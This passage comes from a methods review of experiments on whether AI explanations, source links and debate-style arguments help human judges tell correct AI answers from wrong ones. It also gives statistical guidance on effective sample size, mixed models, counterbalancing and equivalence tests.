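If an explanation raises judges' acceptance of correct answers by a and of wrong answers by b, it improves their average accuracy only when the share of correct answers, p, is above b / (a + b). For example, if acceptance rises by 10 percentage points for correct answers and 20 for wrong ones, the break-even share is 67%. Above that share, average accuracy rises even though judges reject fewer wrong answers, so the harm is visible only if the experimenter reports results for correct and wrong answers separately.

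In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The pairs were no more accurate with explanations than with the recommendation alone.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested a more dangerous case, in which the errors are systematic. They showed clinicians diagnostic advice from a deliberately biased model, sometimes with markings on the image to explain the advice. These explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased advice, even though someone who studied the markings might have noticed that the model was relying on the wrong features.

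### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 people, separates the two cases most clearly. The researchers began with 32 factual questions and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four of them. For each question, GPT-4o had written one explanation for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published agreement rates.

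| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | Accuracy, AI right half the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

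The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. Their wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones, so people without any support agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11 points when it was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The rise for wrong answers is smaller partly because people already accepted most of them. The change in d′ is about as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which a general shift towards acceptance can't produce. But explanations would look better than links if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time.

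Participants' ratings suggest why explanations failed to expose errors. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification for an answer without an explanation at 2.6 when the answer was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. With an explanation, both ratings rose to 5.5. Explanations also made participants less likely to write down a follow-up question. After a wrong answer, 65% did so without an explanation and 28% with one.

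Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence against their own conclusion. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. People who saw no explanation agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and these three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

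The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without links. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap between the first two groups may reflect how careful they were. The researchers found that all the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant pages might have made wrong answers look better supported without giving anyone a way to find the error.

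### Search results and arguments for both sides

A judge who doesn't get an explanation might get the raw evidence instead. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared the two with 80 crowd workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible. The 16 people in each group saw one of the following:

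- the claim alone;
- the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs;
- an explanation by ChatGPT, which had read those paragraphs and gave a verdict;
- two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false;
- the paragraphs and the single explanation.

Overall, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 minute with the explanation. The explanation seems to be the better format only when the results for ChatGPT's correct and incorrect verdicts are combined.

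| Support | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims less accurately than if they had always accepted its verdict, which was right on 78% of the claims. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than chance and significantly worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious and looked harder.

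Each group gave only about 70 verdicts on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as the one between a single explanation and explanations for both sides (35% against 56%, p = 0.009), but not to tell whether adding the paragraphs to the explanation helped (35% against 43%, p = 0.15).

Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept wrong verdicts, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers in wins, ChatGPT wrote one explanation that put him third and another that put him fifth. A reader with no other information has to pick the one that sounds better. When people explained their verdicts, 42% of their comments compared the strength of the two sides, and another 27% noted that both explanations supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed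 to argue for the wrong one. A more capable model might not make this mistake, so the format could work less well with better AI.

When people saw a single explanation and still rejected a wrong verdict, 41% of their stated reasons were that they had noticed a contradiction. One explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but gave Osterville, Massachusetts, as his place of death and the Bronx as his burial place. Here too, the explanation helped only when it contained a clumsy error. Readers would need outside evidence to catch a wrong explanation that is consistent.

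### Two accounts of why people accept too much

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer. The steps of the paint solution do this because anyone who can divide can check them. Reporting which words influenced a model, or restating its conclusion at greater length, doesn't help a person verify the answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. They had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations did reduce overreliance under some conditions, mainly when a maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. Mazes suit this purpose because checking whether a proposed path hits a wall takes far less work than finding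 a path.

A simple version of the cost argument is that a judge checks an answer if

q × r × v > k

where q is the probability that the judge gives to the answer being wrong, r is the chance that checking would expose the error, v is the value of avoiding a false acceptance, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose q is 10%, r is 80% and v is 50 cents. Checking is then worth 4 cents. If it takes 45 seconds and the judge values time at 10 dollars an hour, it costs 12.5 cents, so the judge accepts the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to 10 seconds lowers the cost to 2.8 cents, and checking becomes worthwhile. But if the explanation also makes the answer look so sound that q falls to 5%, checking is worth only 2 cents, and the judge again accepts without looking.

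This combines the two accounts. Fok and Weld focus on r, which is close to zero when an explanation contains nothing the judge can test. Vasconcelos and colleagues add k and v. In most studies where explanations did harm, the explanations lowered q but barely changed r or k. The accounts lead to different advice when an explanation can't be tested, because higher pay for accuracy will then make judges work harder but not catch more errors. Both accounts fit the limited value of explanations on difficult questions, because a judge who lacks the knowledge can't check the answer even for higher pay.

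Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. One design has people make their own decision before they see the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its format by user satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the designs that protect best against overreliance.

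### Evidence without a verdict

If an explanation misleads by recommending an answer, an experimenter can remove the recommendation and keep the evidence. The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* did this in steps. The team collected 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's language model Gemini and built an AI rater that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Working alone, the rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

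The AI also gave a confidence score. On the 280 sentences where that score was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The team chose the 62% cut-off on the same data, so this accuracy may be slightly too high.

The team then tested nine forms of assistance on the low-confidence sentences, with about 72 people in each group. A tenth group worked unaided. One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the selected quotations. Others saw some or all of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw two opposing arguments, as in a single round of debate.

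Only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw these results were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working unaided. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). These two effects largely cancelled out, as expected on sentences where the AI is right only 60% of the time. The debate format neither raised nor lowered accuracy. It gave people twice as much text as the next longest format, and many may have ignored it.

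Another group of people with the quotations brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. This round was open to everyone from the earlier rounds, though, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, practised people working without assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then, individual unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.65), and the full display with verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate (p = 0.004). An experiment with only beginners would have reached a different conclusion about the same formats than one with only practised raters.

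### Who chooses to check

These results depend on whether people look at the evidence they are offered. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what 199 people did when checking was optional. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could click a button to open a web search, or use other websites and chatbots. A browser extension logged the pages they visited, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked participants whether they had used other sources.

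People checked more out of habit than in response to the answer. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot's correctness had no detectable effect on whether people checked (p = 0.92 for ordinary websites). People were more likely to visit a website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. People who reported more trust in chatbots visited fewer websites, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

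Habitual checking is consistent with the cost account, because people who can't tell which answers are doubtful have the same q for all of them and would sensibly check either every answer or none. But it does mean that a format can't rely on people to check at the right moments. Checking with other AI tools predicted better accuracy, but visiting more ordinary websites did not, probably in part because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead.

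The same experiment varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw answers with emojis, a compliment on the question and a friendly closing line, and they had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as the other half (p = 0.03). The estimated rise for right answers was almost as large but just short of significant (p = 0.057). Because a friendly tone may raise agreement without adding any reasons, an experimenter who compares a chatty explanation with a terse answer could mistake the effect of tone for that of the explanation.

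One study may have found no effect of explanations because the evidence was easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, and four of the verdicts were wrong. Two pieces of evidence were one click away in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. People relied on 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% when they saw the restatement. The differences between the groups were not significant.

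In this study, 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, while participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Easier access is a likely reason for the difference, but the task also encouraged checking. In early trials, people judged whether the claims were true and mostly ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". This gave people who were unsure an easy way to avoid accepting a wrong answer. The explanations still reduced checking. About 56% of people with an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. By a rough calculation, the experiment also can't rule out that explanations raised false acceptance by up to 12 points.

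There may also be few AI errors that people can catch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined separate human and AI judgments on a wide range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people were right in only 8.9% of cases. On tasks like these, a format that only stops people from giving up their own correct judgments can improve only slightly on the AI. To do better, it would have to help people find errors they would otherwise miss.

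### What decides between harm, benefit and no effect

The table applies the break-even formula to four of the experiments, including the study by Irons and colleagues, in which people checked details from news articles. In the rows for Si and colleagues, people in the comparison group didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, so "accepted" means they reached the same verdict.

| Study | Explanation compared with | Correct answers accepted (points) | Wrong answers accepted (points) | Break-even share | AI right in the study | Overall accuracy (points) |
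|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Bare answer | +11 | +5 | 29% | 50% | +3 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Links to sources | +5 | +15 | 75% | 50% | −5 |
| Si and colleagues | Claim alone | +26 | +14 | 35% | 78% | +15 |
| Si and colleagues | Paragraphs | +8 | +19 | 70% | 78% | +1 |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | +7 | +34 | 83% | 70% | −5 |
| *Show me the evidence* | Restated verdict | +3 | +4 | 55% | 50% | 0 |

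In every row, people accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, even where their accuracy rose. The overall result depends mostly on what the explanation is compared with. People do much better with an explanation than with a bare answer or an unaided guess, because the explanation gives them information from the AI. Compared with source text that people can read, an explanation has only a small advantage on correct answers, and the extra false acceptances outweigh it unless the AI is usually right.

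Whether explanations work better than paragraphs depends on how often the AI is right. Si and colleagues found almost no difference between the two because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, just above the break-even point. Before it was given the Wikipedia paragraphs to read, it was right on only 59.5%. At that accuracy, explanations would have been about 3 points worse than paragraphs if people had accepted its answers at the same rates as in the experiment. With a model that is right 95% of the time, explanations would be about 7 points better, but people would still accept 65% of its wrong answers.

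Explanations are most likely to reduce false acceptance when the judge can test them quickly, as in a maze, or when the experimenter uses wrong explanations that contradict themselves. They are most likely to increase it when they come with a verdict, when the judge can't test them and when the evidence takes effort to reach. An experimenter can change the result by moving the evidence from an external link into the same window, by replacing "true or false" with an option to look further, or by testing judges with more practice.

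In the matched experiment outlined earlier, every group gets the same source text, and some groups also get an explanation, with or without a verdict. Putting the source text one click away and recording who opens it could show why explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers. If the increase appears only among people who didn't open the text, the explanation has probably replaced checking. If it also appears among people who did, the explanation has changed how they read the evidence, and making the text easier to reach won't solve the problem.

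## Sample size, order effects and statistical analysis

Thousands of verdicts can provide little evidence if they come from few questions or few judges. Suppose 1,000 verdicts cover 20 questions, ten in each of two formats, with 50 judges per question. If one answer contains a glaring mistake, nearly all of its 50 judges will reject it, so the last 40 verdicts will add almost no information about the format beyond the first ten.

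The *effective sample size* is the number of independent verdicts that would give an equally precise result:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of verdicts, m is the number per question, and ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between questions. If judges are right 75% of the time on average, a ρ of 0.1 means accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. In the example, N_eff is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 170. A 10-point gap between the formats would be only 1.5 times its standard error. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would give 3.7 times, which would wrongly look like strong evidence.

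Adding judges hardly increases the effective sample size. Ten times as many judges would give 10,000 verdicts but an effective sample size of only about 196, and no number of judges could raise it above 200 (20 / 0.1). Spreading the original 1,000 verdicts over 200 questions would raise it to about 714.

The formula applies in this form when each question appears in only one format. If every question appears in every format, differences in difficulty between questions cancel out of the comparison, and precision depends on how much the format's effect varies from question to question.

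The same formula works for judges, with m as the number of verdicts per judge. Recchia and colleagues avoided both problems in their first study by having 192 people each answer four questions from a pool of 192. At a ρ of 0.1, with four verdicts per question, the 768 verdicts are equivalent to about 590 independent ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* collected 2,464 verdicts, but on only 12 questions. Each question appeared in every format, which helps in comparing formats, but at the same ρ these verdicts would be equivalent to at most 120 independent ones for estimating how often people accept answers to such questions in general.

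### Questions as a random sample

Researchers routinely treat their judges as a sample and ask whether a result would hold for other people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, argue that researchers should ask the same about the words, faces or other items that people respond to. A common analysis runs a t-test on the judges' average scores, which tests whether other judges would respond similarly to the same questions. Using it to draw conclusions about questions in general makes false positives much more common. The same researchers demonstrated this bias with invented and well-known real data in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

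*Statistical power* is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. With few questions, power levels off below 100% however many judges take part. In one design that Judd and colleagues describe, every judge responds to every question, but each question belongs to only one condition. If differences between questions account for 30% of the variation, their formula gives a maximum power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation of about 20% with eight questions and 70% with 32.

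An experimenter can often add questions without giving any judge more work. For example, 30 judges could all answer the same 15 questions, but splitting them into three groups of ten, each with a different 15, raises the total to 45. Repeating an experiment with the same questions also repeats any effects peculiar to those questions, so *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new and often larger set.

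A few absurd wrong answers could account for most of a format's measured d′. Lie detection research may have a similar problem. According to *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024), people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, and some researchers attribute the small margin over chance to a handful of very poor liars.

### A model of acceptance

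A *probit mixed model* can estimate a format's effect while allowing for differences between judges and between questions. It predicts P, the probability that a judge accepts an answer:

z(P) = b₀ + b₁g + b₂X + b₃gX + judge terms + question terms

As before, g is +½ for a correct answer and −½ for a wrong one, and X is 0 for the old format and 1 for the new one. The table shows each term's meaning and its value for the earlier example, with format A as the old one and format B as the new one.

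| Term | Meaning | From A to B |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Leaning towards acceptance in the old format (−c) | 0.51 |
| b₁ | Discriminability in the old format (d′) | 1.53 |
| b₂ | Change in leaning (positive means readier to accept) | −0.77 |
| b₃ | Change in d′ | +0.03 |

The interaction, b₃, therefore shows whether the new format helps judges tell correct answers from wrong ones, and b₂ shows whether it makes them more or less willing to accept answers of both kinds.

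These meanings depend on coding correctness as ±½. If the experimenter uses 1 and 0 instead, b₂ becomes the change in acceptance of wrong answers alone. A format that made judges accept more correct answers and the same number of wrong ones would have a b₂ of zero, even though judges had become more inclined to accept answers overall.

The judge terms account for differences between people in leaning and in ability to discriminate. The question terms account for some answers looking more convincing than others. If the design permits, both sets of terms should also let the format's effect vary, since a diagram may help some people, or suit some questions, more than others.

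The model estimates how widely these terms vary and pulls extreme individual values towards the average. A judge who accepted all five correct answers therefore gets a finite d′ without the experimenter adding half a case to the counts. The model also avoids the understated d′ that pooling produces. If a typical judge has a d′ of 1.5 and judges' leanings vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, the pooled verdicts give a d′ of only about 1.17.

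Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend this model for judgments of lies and truths, which have the same structure as judgments of wrong and correct answers. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to fit such models step by step.

A statistical model can fail to converge when there is too little data for its number of terms. Recchia and colleagues also reported simpler models without judge or question terms because their full models sometimes failed to converge. Judd and colleagues generally favour including every term the design can support, then dropping the most complex interactions if the model doesn't converge.

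### Recounting a comparison of six formats

Lim and colleagues report percentages for six formats without significance tests, but their appendix gives the counts. Participants falsely rejected 2 of 26 correct solutions (7.7%) with plain step-by-step reasoning and 5 of 24 (20.8%) with subproblems. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for this difference. A single test across all six formats gives a p-value of about 0.7. If the true rates were 7.7% and 20.8%, an experiment would need about 110 correct solutions per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

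The evidence on locating errors is stronger. Among participants who named a faulty step, 21 of 22 chose the right one with plain reasoning, compared with 12 of 21 with the plan format (p ≈ 0.004). Among everyone who saw an error, 21 of 24 and 12 of 24 did so (p ≈ 0.011). But six formats make 15 pairs, and testing every pair would produce at least one "significant" difference more than a third of the time even if all the formats were equally good. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 15 to correct for this gives 0.0033, and neither p-value is below it. A single test across all six formats, among people who named a step, gives p ≈ 0.003, so the formats probably differed on these solutions.

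Whether the formats would differ on other solutions is less certain. The team planted errors in nine problems, but plain reasoning and plans each had flawed solutions for only six of them, with about four judges per solution. Nine participants named the wrong step in a plan. If the error in just two of the six flawed plans could reasonably be placed in either of two steps, those two plans could explain eight of the nine mistakes. The tests above treat every judgment as independent, so their p-values are probably too small.

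### One format per judge, or all of them

An experimenter can give each judge one format (a *between-judge* design) or several (a *within-judge* design). The within-judge design is more precise because differences in skill between judges affect every format equally. Suppose 100 judges give 20 verdicts each, and their true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the judges use one format and half use another, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. If every judge gives ten verdicts in each format, it is about 2.0 points. The between-judge design would need 200 judges to match this, assuming the format's effect is the same for every judge.

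The drawback is *carry-over*, in which one format affects how judges perform with the next. This is most obvious when the same problem recurs, as it did for Lim and colleagues' judges. A counterbalanced design avoids this by rotating the formats across sets of questions:

| Judges | Questions 1–10 | Questions 11–20 | Questions 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Bare answer | Steps | Quoted source |
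| Group 2 | Steps | Quoted source | Bare answer |
| Group 3 | Quoted source | Bare answer | Steps |

Each judge uses all three formats but never sees a question twice, and each question appears in all three formats. Differences in judges' skill and question difficulty therefore cancel out when the formats are compared. Ideally, each question also has a correct and a wrong answer, and half of the judges who see it in a given format get each answer. Otherwise the questions shown with wrong answers may be harder than the rest.

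Judges can carry over a skill from one format to the next even when no question recurs. Suppose judges who start with plain steps are right 60% of the time, and judges who start with a diagram are right 70% of the time. Using the diagram teaches judges what to look for, so those who see it first then score 68% with plain steps. Judges learn nothing from plain steps that helps them with diagrams. If half of the judges start with each format, plain steps will average 64% and the diagram 70%, so the measured benefit will be 6 points instead of 10. Random ordering doesn't remove this bias. The experimenter can check for it by comparing only the first format each judge used, but this is a between-judge comparison with half the data.

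Learning and fatigue matter even if the formats don't affect each other. If all judges use format A before format B, practice favours B and fatigue favours A. Kirchner and colleagues' month-long pilot had this problem. Varying the order for each judge spreads both effects evenly between the formats. Including trial position and its interaction with format in the statistical model then shows whether a format's advantage grows or shrinks as judges gain experience.

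Between-judge designs are better when a format needs a lot of training, or when judges who see several formats might guess which one the experimenter hopes will win. They also match ordinary use more closely, since most people will see an assistant's answers in only one format.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An experimenter who chooses among several formats, outcomes and exclusion rules can often find a significant result by chance. *Preregistration*, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data, limits this. For a study of formats, the most useful things to specify in advance are the main outcome, the pairs of formats to compare, the terms in the statistical model, the number of judges and questions, and the rules for excluding participants.

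Recchia and colleagues' results show why the distinction between planned and unplanned tests matters. They preregistered the prediction that reading arguments for both answers would widen the gap between how far people moved towards the model's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. This is close to a test of discriminability, and it found no significant effect (p = 0.48 in the simpler model and 0.45 in the full one). People who read the arguments did move less towards the model's answer overall (p = 0.01 to 0.02), which looks more like a change in leaning. Their greater accuracy when the model was wrong came from an unplanned analysis. That result may reflect only the change in leaning, and a new experiment would have to confirm it.

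### Showing that a format makes no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two formats are equally good, because a small experiment will often miss a real difference. To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter needs an *equivalence test*. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. This margin should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The test supports equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

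In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read arguments for both answers and people who didn't differed by 4 points. Each group gave 384 verdicts, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points and the 90% interval runs from −1.4 to +9.4. The groups therefore fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The arguments may have done nothing, or they may have helped by as much as 9 points. If they made no difference, the study would need about 1,400 independent verdicts per group for an 80% chance of passing the test.

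Their second study supports a claim of equivalence much better. Judges with research guidance were 1 point less accurate than judges without it, and scores varied little (the standard deviation was about 4 points in the group without guidance). If scores varied similarly in the other group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.3 to +0.3 points, well inside a 5-point margin. This shows that the guidance hardly changed overall accuracy on those 48 questions. It could still have changed false acceptance and false rejection in opposite directions, which would need separate tests.

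### How large an effect a study could miss

If p is the typical accuracy and each format has n independent verdicts, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

| Comparison | Verdicts per format | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' students, with and without a justification | 152 | 12 points |
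| Recchia and colleagues' first study, with and without arguments for both answers | 384 | 9 points |
| The same study, only when the model was wrong | 96 | 20 points |
| Si and colleagues, only when ChatGPT was wrong | about 70 | 23 points |

The second and third rows show that when the AI is usually right, an experiment can detect a moderate change in overall accuracy but miss a very large change in how often judges catch errors.

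These figures assume independent verdicts. If each format has its own 20 questions and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the smallest difference an experiment can detect with 400 verdicts per format is about 15 points instead of 9. With 1,600 verdicts per format, it is about 14 points instead of 5.

A power analysis should cover the comparison that readers care about. Recchia and colleagues planned their first study to have 85% power to detect a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) when comparing people's accuracy with the model's own. But testing whether the arguments helped meant comparing two groups of 96 people, which gave only about 28% power to detect an effect of that size.

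Experiments that measure both d′ and c usually estimate d′ less precisely. This is because d′ is the difference between z(H) and z(F), while c is half their sum with the sign reversed, so the standard error of d′ is about twice as large. With 200 correct and 200 wrong answers in each format, and acceptance rates like those in formats A and B, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 in c or 0.6 in d′. Benk and Miller found significant changes of 0.19 to 0.34 in c and none in d′, but by a rough calculation, a change in d′ of nearly 0.4 could also have failed to reach significance. A result like theirs is good evidence that a format changes judges' leaning but weak evidence that it leaves their discriminability unchanged.
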